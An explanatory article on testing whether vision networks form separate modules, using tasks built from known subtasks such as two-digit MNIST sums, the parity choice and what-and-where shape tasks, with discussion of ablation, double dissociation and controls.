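# Testing whether vision networks form separate modules, using tasks with known subtasks

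## What the test asks

A neural network is modular to the extent that different parts of it do different jobs. Engineers sometimes build the parts in by hand. More often they train one undivided network on a whole task, and it is then unclear whether the work is divided among its parts or spread over all of them. Researchers test this on vision networks, which take images as input, by building a task from known subtasks, training a network on the whole task, and looking for parts of the trained network that handle each subtask.

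The test checks whether a trained network contains a module for each subtask. A subtask is a part of the whole task that the designer can state and score separately. A module is a subset of the weights or neurons that does one subtask and that an experimenter can remove with little harm to the other subtasks. In a typical example, the network receives a picture of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 and should output their sum, 8. A person would read the left digit, read the right digit and add, and each of these steps is a subtask.

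Much of the interest in modules comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. A network of any real size is too large to understand all at once, but if it divides into modules, researchers can study them one at a time and then combine the findings. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to look for modules. If the network doesn't divide this way, explaining how it reads the left digit may require describing most of the network.

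### Neurons, weights and layers

A network consists of neurons, units that each hold one number, called the neuron's activity. To compute it, the computer multiplies the activities of other neurons by weights (the strengths of the connections), adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first holds the pixels of the image, the last gives the answer, and the ones in between are called hidden layers.

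Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and the training program measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats many thousands of times, and no one assigns weights to subtasks. Bullinaria points out in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that training on one example changes performance on others. If two examples require similar changes to the weights, the changes add up, and if they require opposite changes, they cancel. Sharing weights between two subtasks can therefore help or hurt, depending on how similar the subtasks are.

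In a fully connected network, a weight connects every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, applying the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a map of responses called a channel, and studies of modularity often treat a whole channel as one neuron. Many of these tasks use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Even a small network can learn to recognize these digits, so a single digit is a convenient building block for larger tasks.

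### Why ordinary image classification cannot settle the matter

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and trucks, and one group of its neurons responds to fur. It is hard to tell whether this group is a fur module, because nobody knows the right way to divide recognising a cat into parts. The parts could be fur, ears and whiskers, or textures and outlines, or something with no name. An observer can probably find a description to fit any group of neurons that a search identifies.

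In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary image classifiers. In their ideal modular network, every subtask is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons carries out each subtask, and each group carries out only one. They could not check these conditions automatically without a list of subtasks, so as stand-ins they measured how far performance fell when they switched a group off and how consistently the neurons in a group responded to the same features of the input. Groups they had found from the network's connections or activity were important more often than random groups, though not always more important on average. The groups are evidently not arbitrary, but what each one does is still unknown.

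Removing parts does not supply the missing list either. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time while it ran three games. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and another 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because transistors do simple jobs, such as adding bits, that one game happens to need at a moment when another does not. A naive observer might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor", and Jonas and Kording could call that conclusion false only because engineers know how the chip works. They add that they might have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip perform a single function, such as one arithmetic operation over and over.

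Another problem is that many different explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to test every way of keeping part of it and switching off the rest. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

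### What the answer key covers

A task with known subtasks lets researchers specify in advance what a module must do. In the digit-sum task, the designer knows before training that the left and right digits both matter, and can score the network on each. A group of neurons counts as a module only if it performs one of these subtasks, so a group that merely responds to loops in the left digit does not qualify.

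The key only describes how the task divides into subtasks, and the network may not follow that division. There are only a hundred ordered pairs of digits, so a network could in principle learn a separate template for each pair without ever reading a digit by itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a stricter sort of key, in which researchers translate a known program directly into weights, or force a network during training to follow a known procedure. These networks are good for evaluating search methods because their mechanism is known. They provide little evidence about how an ordinary network would organise the same task, since researchers fixed the organisation beforehand.

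The key also doesn't guarantee that a search will find only one candidate for each subtask, though adding subtasks seems to reduce the number. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, with no significant change after that.

### Wiring and function

"Modular" can refer to how a network is connected or to what its parts do. Structural modularity is the degree to which the network divides into groups of units with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Measuring it requires only the weights. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts do different subtasks, and measuring it requires running the network.

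A network's wiring can be divided into separate parts without any division of labour between them. If we train two small, unconnected networks to output the sum of two digits, showing both digits to each, and average their answers, the combined network's wiring splits perfectly into two halves, but each half identifies both digits and adds them.

The reverse case is a little more contrived. Suppose one group of neurons reads the left digit and another reads the right. Two neurons in the left group always have the same activity, and both connect to one neuron in the right group, with weights of +5 and −5. Their contributions cancel on every image, so they pass on no information about the left digit. But methods that group neurons by their connections, including the one Filan and colleagues use, generally consider the size of a weight and ignore its sign, so they would count a strong link of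 10 between the groups. With enough such pairs, these methods would find no boundary between the groups, even though an experimenter could delete the whole left group and the network could still read the right digit.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the first kind of mismatch in trained networks. They gave each of two 25-neuron groups one digit and varied the number of connections between the groups. On their scale, where 0.5 means complete structural separation, the groups showed only weak division of labour even above 0.4. By their formula, a score of 0.4 still leaves about one in nine of the possible cross-connections in place, roughly 70 in each direction, for a task that needs only a single bit to cross each way. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests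 a general reason for such mismatches: separate wiring produces separate functions only if the paths that signals take through the network respect the boundaries between groups.

### Specialisation and reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) split functional modularity into two easily confused properties: specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights each time the same function is needed.

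The digit sum uses the same function, reading a digit, twice. One network might have separate readers for the left and right positions, plus an adder. Another might have one reader for both positions, plus an adder. If the answer key has one module per digit, the second network fails because removing its reader leaves it unable to read either digit.

That verdict would be perverse. Writing the same digit-reading routine twice is bad programming practice. The single reader also learns from twice as many digits, and it should be able to read a 7 on the right even if none appeared there during training. Csordás and colleagues want reuse for much the same reasons, data efficiency and better generalisation. The second network is also specialised, but by operation, with one part reading digits and another adding them.

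Both properties come in degrees and can vary from layer to layer, so a single yes or no can describe a whole network badly. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five arithmetic rules applied to the same pair of numbers, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Weights in the early layers tended to serve several rules, while the later layers had more weights that served only one.

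### What removing a part can show

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which abilities suffer. Suppose an experimenter ablates a group of neurons and the network can no longer read the left digit but still reads the right one. Neuropsychologists, who draw the same kind of inference from patients with brain damage, call this a single dissociation. It suggests that those neurons specialize in reading the left digit, but that subtask may just be more easily disrupted by any damage.

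In a double dissociation, removing part A harms subtask A and spares B, and removing part B harms B and spares A. One subtask being more fragile than the other cannot easily explain both results. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity. They treat the more common evidence, that a neuron responds more to one function than to another, as a proxy. A neuron can respond to the left digit without the rest of the network using that response. They also point out that the removed part need not be a set of neurons, because two functions can involve all the same neurons and still be separable as different patterns of activity across them.

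Even a double dissociation, the gold standard, can be misleading. Bullinaria describes how an apparent one can arise when both subtasks depend on a single shared resource. Suppose that, as damage increases, subtask A loses accuracy early and then levels off, while subtask B holds up at first and then collapses. B does better under light damage and A does better under heavy damage, which together look like a double dissociation. This pattern differs from a real one because the heavier damage is worse for both subtasks. In a convincing result, each subtask suffers more from the removal of its own part than from the removal of the other. Results from very small networks can also be misleading, because a single neuron can act as a module by itself.

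Researchers disagree about whether a properly distributed network can produce a double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reported one between concrete and abstract words in a network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and had no separable components. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Plaut also found, perhaps more usefully in practice, that the effects of equally large lesions varied enough that he warned against drawing strong conclusions from single cases. An experimenter should therefore repeat the removal many times before trusting the result.

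### The steps in order

In full, the test runs as follows.

1. Build a task whose subtasks each have a score of their own, for example by controlling which digit appears in each half of the image.
2. Write down the expected division, and what the later steps would show with and without it.
3. Train the network on the whole task until it performs well, then freeze the weights.
4. Find candidate parts, either by grouping neurons or by searching for weights that suffice for one subtask.
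5. Remove each candidate and score every subtask again.
6. Compare the results with controls.

The second step is easy to skip, but it is probably the most important. For the digit sum, it might produce a table like this one.

| Organisation of the network | Remove the part found for the left digit | Remove the part found for the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reader for each digit | Left fails, right survives | Right fails, left survives |
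| One reader used for both | Both fail | Both fail |
| Everything tangled together | Both fail | Both fail |
| Two complete copies of the solution | Little harm to either | Little harm to either |

The second and third rows are identical, so these two removals cannot distinguish a modular network that reuses its digit-reading module from a network without separate modules. The designer would need another subtask that involves no digits, such as naming the background colour. Removing a shared digit-reading module should leave the network able to name the colour, while damage to a network without separate modules should impair that ability too.

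In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) had networks pick the odd one out among four images, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. They expected that if a network handled "inside" and "touching" separately, a subnetwork found for "inside" would do better on "inside" than on "touching" when run on its own, and removing it would leave the network better on "touching" than on "inside". If the network had learned only the combination, they expected no difference between the two subtasks in either experiment.

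Controls matter because a search for modules can seem to succeed on a network that has none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends running the same analysis on such a network for comparison. Other controls are narrower. Hod and colleagues compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, to separate the effect of removing those particular neurons from the effect of removing that many. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and regrouped the neurons each time, because a few large weights among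 many small ones can produce apparent groups by chance.

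## Building a task from two images

The easiest way to build a task with known subtasks is to put two small images into one input and require an answer that depends on both. Researchers have done this in several ways, and seemingly minor choices, such as whether to add or multiply the digits shown in the images, affect how much of the input the network needs to use.

### Halves and stack

Filan and colleagues squeezed two MNIST images to half their width and placed them side by side. The combined image is still 28 by 28 pixels, so it fits a network designed for single digits. In the main version, halves-diff, both digits are random and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum (the sum modulo 10), so a 7 beside a 6 gives 3. In the control version, halves-same, both images show the same digit, and that digit is the answer.

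In halves-diff, some neurons could process the left half and others the right, with no need for connections between the two groups until the network combines their results. Halves-same offers no such advantage. Filan and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on halves-diff to divide into groups more cleanly than those trained on halves-same, and they found this when they measured each network relative to shuffled copies of its weights.

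They made the same two versions from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten numbered classes. Trousers are class 1 and bags are class 8, so the correct answer for trousers beside a bag is 9. For the network, this is no more arbitrary than adding digits, because the pixels of a handwritten 3 don't convey a quantity either.

Convolutional networks need a different layout. A filter responds to the same stroke in either half of the image, so its channel carries information about both digits. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, then discards some of the information about where the stroke was. In the network that Filan and colleagues used, two rounds of pooling shrink each map to a few cells across, which is still enough to roughly tell left from right. But a study that treats each channel as one neuron is unlikely to find a channel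 for the left digit, however the later layers are organised.

They solved this with the stack datasets, which put each image in its own input channel, as a colour photograph has separate channels for red, green and blue. A filter has separate weights for each input channel, so a neuron in the first layer can respond to one digit and ignore the other. The answers in the two versions, stack-diff and stack-same, follow the same rules as before.

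### Why the sum requires both digits

If the two digits are independent and every digit is equally likely, knowing one digit gives no information about the sum modulo 10. Suppose the left digit is 3. As the right digit goes from 0 to 9, the answer is 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2, so each answer occurs exactly once. The same is true for any other left digit. A network that reads the left digit perfectly and ignores the right one is therefore correct 10% of the time, no better than a network that ignores the image.

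Without the modulo 10, one digit would reveal part of the answer. A 9 on the left, for example, would rule out every sum below 9. On average, one digit would provide about 0.7 bits of information about the sum, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. The classes would also be unbalanced, since ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one adds up to 18.

Because the task requires both digits, overall accuracy gives an estimate of how well the network recognizes each one. Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks got 92.6% of the halves-diff test images right. If a network recognizes each digit correctly with probability *p*, errors on the two digits are independent, and the network always combines the digits correctly, then it is right with probability *p*². So *p* is the square root of 0.926, or about 96%. Two errors can also cancel out, for example if the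 network mistakes 3 and 5 for 4 and 4, but at this error rate that adds only about 0.02 percentage points to overall accuracy.

On the same assumptions, the network's accuracy on either digit can't be much lower than that. Even if it read one digit perfectly, it would have to read the other correctly about 92.6% of the time. For comparison, the same kind of network classified 98.0% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. Squeezing the images probably accounts for some of the gap, but I doubt it accounts for all of it.

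Although the digits keep their full width in stack-diff, the convolutional networks' 91.4% accuracy works out to only about 96% per digit, compared with 99.2% for the same kind of network on single digits.

None of this shows how the network arrives at the answer. Hod and colleagues, who also used halves-diff, describe one way it could do the final step. Suppose earlier layers have identified both digits, so that one of ten neurons is active for the left digit and one of ten for the right, each with activity 1. The next layer has 100 neurons, one for each ordered pair of digits. Each adds the activities of its two digit neurons and subtracts 1, so its total is 1 if both digits are present and 0 or less otherwise. Negative totals become 0, so only the neuron for the correct pair is active, and it connects to the correct answer. The networks tested have more than 100 neurons in the layer before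 the output, so they have room for this solution. In it, separate parts of the network identify the two digits, but the addition is just a lookup table with 100 entries. A designer who lists addition as a third subtask may therefore not find anything more compact.

### The parity choice

Béna and Goodman wanted a task that two parts of a network could solve with very little communication. The network sees two digits and must return one of them. If both are even or both are odd, the answer is the first digit, and otherwise it is the second. For 0 and 3 the parities differ, so the answer is 3. In symbols, let σ be (D₁ + D₂) modulo 2. The answer is D₁ when σ is 0 and D₂ when σ is 1. (The formula in the paper has the two digits the other way round, but this version matches its worked example and its remarks about balance.)

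Suppose one part of the network reads the first digit, another reads the second, and either can produce the answer. Each part sends the other a single bit indicating whether its digit is odd. Both can then compare the parities, so the part with the correct digit outputs it and the other outputs nothing.

One bit sent from the first part to the second is enough to solve the task if the stronger output is taken as the answer, which is the rule Béna and Goodman use when the two parts have separate outputs. The first part sends the parity of its digit and always outputs that digit at medium strength. The second part outputs its own digit strongly if the parities differ and weakly if they match.

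The sum modulo 10 requires the parts to share much more information. If the part that reads the right digit produces the answer, it needs the exact left digit, because each of the ten possibilities leads to a different answer. Sending that digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With the parity choice, an experimenter can therefore remove nearly all the connections between two parts and still have a task that they can solve together.

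Ten of the hundred pairs have equal digits, which causes two problems. A correct answer for these pairs doesn't reveal which digit it came from, and they make the second digit correct more often than the first. The first digit is correct for the 50 pairs with the same parity, while the second is correct for the 50 pairs with different parities and also for the ten equal pairs. A network that always returns the second digit is therefore right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for one that always returns the first.

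Leaving out the pairs of equal digits would not restore the balance, because the answer would be the first digit in 40 of the remaining 90 pairs and the second in 50. Béna and Goodman instead trained their networks to return both the digit the rule selects and the one it rejects. The imbalance is reversed for the rejected digit, so the two cancel out.

### Tasks with several outputs

A single answer makes it harder to score the subtasks. Destroying either the left or the right reader in a network trained on halves-diff drops accuracy to about 10%, so overall accuracy can't show a double dissociation even in a perfectly modular network. One remedy is to keep the left image fixed and vary the right one. If the right reader still works and the damaged left reader sends a constant signal, the network may still give ten different answers for the ten right digits, all wrong by the same amount.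 Béna and Goodman instead trained an extra readout to recover each digit from the network's activity.

The alternative is to give the task several outputs. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) presented two digits together and trained networks with 20 outputs, ten to name the first digit and ten to name the second. This scores the reading of each digit directly. But the network never has to combine the digits, so the "whole task" is two unrelated tasks side by side. The design is best suited to checking a method for finding modules, because a method that can't find two modules here is unlikely to find them in a harder task.

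Shi and colleagues kept the combination and added the separate scores. Their digit-pair arithmetic task presents two full-size MNIST images, 1,568 pixels in all, and requires the results of several rules at once. They defined six rules and trained on the first five:

1. d₁ + d₂
2. d₁ × d₂
3. d₁²
4. d₂²
5. d₁ × (d₁ + d₂)
6. d₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

The network gives each of the five results as a seven-bit binary number, so it has 35 outputs. Seven bits can only represent numbers up to 127, so larger results lose their leading bit, and 162 becomes 34. The two squares are useful for testing modules because each depends on only one of the images. Removing a module that recognizes the left digit should ruin the network's answer for d₁² but not for d₂².

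Patil and colleagues also built a layered task, using only the digits 0 to 7. Each digit has a three-bit binary code, from 000 to 111. The network has three outputs, each a Boolean function of the codes (built from operations such as AND, OR and NOT). For example, one output could be "the first digit is odd and the second is at least 4". The intended solution has two layers of modules, with one module per image in the first and one per output in the second. Using only 0 to 7 keeps the codes balanced, because each bit is 1 for exactly half of the digits. Including 8 and 9 would require a fourth bit that is 1 for only two of the ten digits.

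### Which images to pair

When both images come from the same set, one part of the network could recognise the images in both positions. To make this less useful, Béna and Goodman also ran their task with handwritten letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, and gave each position its own subset of letters. A part trained on the first subset has not been trained to recognise letters from the second. This seems a fairer test of whether two separate parts form, and the division of labour was stronger than when both positions shared a set.

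Filan and colleagues instead mixed MNIST digits with pictures in which the network had to count vertical lines. Each input was either a digit or a set of lines, so the network needed two skills but never had to combine them. The task therefore tests whether different neurons handle different kinds of input, not how a network divides up a single input.

The digits can also be correlated. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two were equal, and found that strong correlation prevented specialisation. This is because a network can then often get the sum right by reading only one digit. Suppose that half of the time the right digit copies the left, and otherwise it is independent. A network that doubles the left digit and gives the last digit of the result is right in all of the copied cases and a tenth of the others, or 55% overall. If the digits always match, it is right every time.

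Halves-same is this extreme case, but it is a slightly awkward control. The network no longer needs to read both images, but the task is also much easier, with fully connected networks reaching 99.3%, compared with 92.6% on halves-diff. A difference between networks trained on the two versions could therefore come from the number of subtasks or from the difficulty. A closer match would use two random digits with only the left one as the answer, which would change the answers from halves-diff but keep the same images.

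If researchers divide the pairs rather than the individual images between training and testing, the same image can appear in both. Patil and colleagues generated 1,000 examples for each of the 100 digit pairs and set aside a fifth of them for validation. Those examples contain 200,000 images, counting repeats, but MNIST has only 70,000, so most of the validation images must also have appeared in training as part of other pairs. This may help explain why all their unpruned networks reached at least 99% accuracy. Shi and colleagues also divided the pairs, but they used only 5,000, so by a rough calculation about 8% of the held-out images had also appeared in training.

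Both studies included every pair of digits in training. A further test is to hold some pairs back, for instance by never showing 3 with 5, to see whether the network has learned to read individual digits or only to recognise pairs. This works well when the network outputs the two digits separately, but badly when it outputs their sum. A network that reads each digit perfectly and then looks up the sum in a table would have no entry for the missing pair, so it could fail the test despite having learned to read digits.

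### Checking for shortcuts

A designer can calculate, before training anything, the best accuracy possible from one digit alone. The table below shows this accuracy for independent digits and how much information one reader must send the other. The last two rows use one binary position from each digit, as in the layered task.

| Required answer | Best accuracy from one digit | Information to exchange |
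|---|---|---|
| Sum modulo 10 | 10% | About 3.3 bits |
| Parity choice | 50% from the first, 60% from the second | 1 bit |
| Product | 19% | Up to about 3.3 bits |
| Square of one digit | 100% from that digit | None |
| AND of two binary positions | 75% | 1 bit |
| XOR of two binary positions | 50% | 1 bit |

The product does worse than the sum because if the left digit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the right digit is. AND has the same weakness more often, since a 0 in either position makes the answer 0. AND is also unbalanced because the answer is 0 in three cases out of four, so a network that always outputs 0 scores 75% without using either digit.

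Unbalanced outputs can make a network look more competent than it is, especially when accuracy is averaged over many binary outputs, as in Shi and colleagues' task. Under their addition rule, the largest possible sum is 18, which needs only five binary digits, so the first two of the seven are always 0. The third is 1 for six of the hundred pairs. A network that always gave the most common value in each position, regardless of the images, would get about 72% of the binary digits right. If removing a module lowers accuracy on addition from 98% to 72%, the network may have entirely lost the ability to add.

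Even when the task is to give the sum modulo 10, one digit can provide a little information about the answer if the digits are not quite uniform. About 11% of MNIST images show a 1, so if designers pick images at random, a network that reads only the left digit can do slightly better than chance by assuming the right digit is 1. Excluding equal pairs has a similar effect. A 3 on the left then rules out the answer 6, and each even answer comes from eight pairs while each odd answer comes from ten. These effects are far too small to explain an accuracy above 90%, but they could matter when testing whether a damaged network can still read the second digit at all.

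## Building a task from several properties of one image

In an attribute-combination task, the answer depends on two or more properties of the same image, such as the shape of an object and its position. The subtasks use the same pixels, so the designer can't point to separate pixels for each one, as they can in a picture of two digits. If a network has separate parts for the subtasks, those parts have to diverge at some later layer, perhaps quite late. Suppose the network must judge whether one shape is inside another and whether the two touch. Both judgements depend on where the outlines are, so the most efficient solution is to find the outlines once and use them for both. Removing the neurons that find outlines would then damage both subtasks, even if the rest of the network divided perfectly.

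Changing one property while keeping the other constant is also harder than swapping one of the images in a two-digit task. The designer needs images that differ in only one property, and simple artificial pictures make this much easier.

### What and where

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, trained small networks to identify a shape and its position. The primate brain processes these two properties along different pathways, and the researchers wanted to know whether this separation makes the two tasks easier.

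The input is a 5-by-5 grid of cells, each on or off. A shape is a pattern of five "on" cells within a 3-by-3 block. There are nine shapes, and the block fits into the grid in nine positions, which makes 81 images. Every shape occurs once in every position, so knowing the shape gives no information about the position. The network has nine outputs for the shape and nine for the position.

Even a single cell can be evidence about both the block's position and its shape. If the top-left cell of the grid is on, the block must be in the top-left position, because no other position covers that corner. This also rules out every shape whose own top-left cell is off.

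The networks had 18 hidden neurons, all connected to the whole grid. In the unsplit version, each hidden neuron also connected to all 18 outputs. In the split version, some connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs. Rueckl and colleagues compared the error that remained after a fixed amount of training and found that splitting helped only when both groups had enough hidden neurons. Kosslyn also co-authored *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990), which summarises the result more favourably. It reports that the split network learned much more efficiently than the unsplit one when its hidden neurons were divided in the right proportion.

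The right split assigns most of the hidden neurons to identifying the shape, because identifying the position is much easier. Jacobs and Jordan point out in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that the position subtask is linearly separable, which means that a network can recognise each position by comparing a weighted sum of the cells with a threshold, without a hidden layer.

Whereas Rueckl and colleagues imposed the split themselves, Jacobs and Jordan let training determine it, building on their earlier work with Barto on the same task. Their system contained three separate networks, called experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden neurons. Each expert received the image and a signal indicating whether to name the shape or the position. A fourth network, the gate, received only this signal and determined how much each expert contributed to the answer. One of the two larger experts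 always learned the shapes and the expert without hidden neurons always learned the positions, although one larger expert could have learned both tasks or the two larger experts could have learned one each.

The easy job went to the simplest expert, which is impressive. The assignment of the two jobs to different experts is less surprising, because the gate received no information about the image and could only divide the work by job.

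### How much depends on the learning rule

Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, used the same task but let the architecture evolve. Each network in a simulated population of 200 inherited its learning rates and the numbers of hidden neurons connected to the shape outputs, the position outputs or both. The best-performing networks were more likely to reproduce. When training minimised squared error, as in the original study, the population evolved from unsplit to almost completely split. When it minimised cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, the population evolved to be completely unsplit, and these networks learned clearly better than the split ones. Doubling the hidden neurons to 36 made little difference with cross-entropy, but with squared error the outcome became erratic and could depend on the random seed.

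Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, later traced the difference to how each measure corrects large errors. If an output neuron has activity *o*, between 0 and 1, and its correct value is *t*, the correction is proportional to *t* − *o* with cross-entropy and to (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) with squared error. The extra factor, *o*(1 − *o*), is close to zero whenever the output is close to 0 or 1. For example, if the correct value is 1 and the output is 0.01, the correction is 0.99 with cross-entropy but only about 0.01 with squared error. An output of 0.5 is much less wrong, yet its squared-error correction is 0.125, about 13 times larger.

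When the two subtasks share hidden neurons, they can require opposite changes to the same weights, which sometimes pushes an output to the wrong extreme. With squared error, the output recovers slowly, so splitting the hidden neurons between the subtasks helps by preventing this interference. With cross-entropy, the output recovers quickly, and the network performs better when it keeps all its connections.

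Rueckl and colleagues had used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which only partly avoids the problem. When Bullinaria kept squared error but added 0.1 to the factor *o*(1 − *o*) to keep it above zero, the best networks were again unsplit. The learning rule also mattered more than the architecture. Even split networks learned faster with cross-entropy than the best networks did with the original rule.

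With the better learning rule, unsplit networks remained the best choice from 9 hidden neurons, the minimum for this task, up to 1,000. Splitting became useful again only when Bullinaria limited the number of connections. As he tightened the limit, the number of hidden neurons serving both subtasks fell steadily, to almost zero when he allowed half the connections. A fully split network needs exactly half the connections between its hidden and output layers, because each hidden neuron connects to 9 of the 18 outputs.

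Whether splitting a network helps also depends on the task. Bullinaria trained other networks to classify pairs of numbers in two ways at once. For one pair of classifications, the best network was unsplit when every connection was allowed, while for another it was split at any level of connectivity. So I wouldn't take the what-and-where results as evidence that separate modules are generally better for vision. Those experiments also measured learning speed on 81 images shown repeatedly, and didn't test generalisation to new images.

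None of this shows that an unsplit network would divide itself. Bullinaria thinks it usually won't, because ordinary training tends to spread the processing across the whole hidden layer. He is also sceptical of systems with experts and a gate, since they are hard to build without a bias towards modularity. When he removed that bias and let the other settings evolve, he found the same difference between squared error and cross-entropy.

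### The odd one out

Lepori and colleagues designed an odd-one-out task that requires a network to combine properties, whereas the what-and-where networks output their two properties separately. They extended an existing collection of image datasets using three properties: whether one shape is inside another, whether the shapes touch, and number. Each pair of properties gives one rule, so there are three rules.

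Under the inside-and-touching rule, the odd image is the one that lacks at least one of the two properties. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and chooses the image whose list is least similar to the others. It has no output that labels a property. Random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

There are four kinds of image, and the kind that serves as the odd one out determines which subtask the network needs.

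| | Touching | Not touching |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Follows the rule | Odd one out; isolates "touching" |
| Outside | Odd one out; isolates "inside" | Odd one out; isolates neither |

A network that can judge "inside" but not "touching" always finds the odd image if that image comes from the bottom row. If the odd image comes from the top right, the network can't distinguish the four images and has to guess. If the three kinds of odd image are equally common, it is right in two thirds of cases and a quarter of the remaining third, or 75% overall. All the networks that Lepori and colleagues trained scored above 99%, so they must have used information about both properties.

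Each of the two test sets uses a cell that isolates one subtask. The odd image is always outside and touching in the first set, and inside and not touching in the second. The other three images are always inside and touching, as they were in training. Lepori and colleagues left out the bottom-right cell because either property is enough to identify the odd image there. A complete network should do well on both sets, so they are informative only after the experimenter has removed part of the network. A subnetwork that judges only "inside" should score close to 100% on the first set and about 25% on the second.

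Finding the subnetworks requires different sets of images. For "inside", any image with one shape inside another follows the rule, whether or not the shapes touch, and the odd image shows the shapes outside each other. The subnetwork therefore has to ignore whether the shapes touch, which the complete network learned to use.

### Several ways to divide the same rule

A network could also score perfectly in training and on both test sets by using a single template for "inside and touching". Lepori and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing weights, but the results varied between networks.

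But a network that does divide the rule might not divide it into "inside" and "touching". It could use any pair of yes-or-no properties that are both true only when the image follows the rule. Both properties must be true in the top-left cell of the table, and they cannot both be true in any other cell. If neither property is sufficient by itself, each must also be true in at least one of the other three cells. There are six such pairs.

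The table below shows what would happen on the two test sets if an experimenter removed one property and the answer then depended only on the other. "Both or neither" is true if one shape is inside the other and touching it, or outside the other and not touching it.

| First property | Second property | Remove the first | Remove the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Touching | "Inside" set fails | "Touching" set fails |
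| Inside | No gap around an inner shape | "Inside" set fails | "Touching" set fails |
| Touching | Not outside and touching | "Touching" set fails | "Inside" set fails |
| Inside | Both or neither | Neither fails | "Touching" set fails |
| Touching | Both or neither | Neither fails | "Inside" set fails |
| Both or neither | At least one of the two | Both fail | Neither fails |

The first three pairs all produce a perfect double dissociation, although the designer intended only the first division. The last pair also consists of two separate parts, but an experimenter would probably conclude that one part of the network handled the whole rule and the other did nothing.

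I doubt that a vision network would often learn "both or neither", which doesn't correspond to anything visible. The second row is more plausible. A network could detect a gap between an outline and the shape it encloses, and nothing in training would push it to detect touching more generally, because an image with the shapes outside each other breaks the rule whether they touch or not.

The sets for finding subnetworks can reveal this, because the one for "touching" includes shapes that are outside each other. A detector for gaps around inner shapes would wrongly accept two separate shapes that lie side by side. So if a search finds no subnetwork for "touching", the network may still be modular, but with modules for different subtasks.

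The problem comes from using AND, because once one property is false, the other doesn't affect the answer. If the network outputs each property separately, as in the what-and-where task, it must determine both for every image, so it gains less from combining them.

### Coloured digits

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, coloured MNIST digits red or green and grouped them by whether they were below 5. The correct answer depended on the digit, while colour was a shortcut, an easy but ultimately misleading cue. The network relied on colour early in training and mainly on the digit only later.

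A designer can turn this into an attribute-combination task by asking whether the digit is both red and below 5. As with any AND of two balanced, independent properties, a network can reach 75% accuracy using only one of them. If "red" and "below 5" agree in nine out of ten images, a network that uses only colour can reach 95%, because the answer is "no" for every green digit and "yes" for nine out of ten red ones. Many designers would accept 95% accuracy as evidence that a network had learned the whole task. The simplest protection is to make every combination equally common, as in the what-and-where images.

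A designer can also test directly whether a network relies on one property. Li and colleagues compare pairs of images that have the same digit class but different colours, and pairs that have the same colour but different digit classes. A network that uses only the digit gives the same answer for both images in a same-digit pair and different answers for the images in a same-colour pair, while a network that uses only colour does the opposite. Their measure of shortcut bias, calculated from these pairs, is 0 for the network that uses only the digit and 1 for the network that uses only colour.

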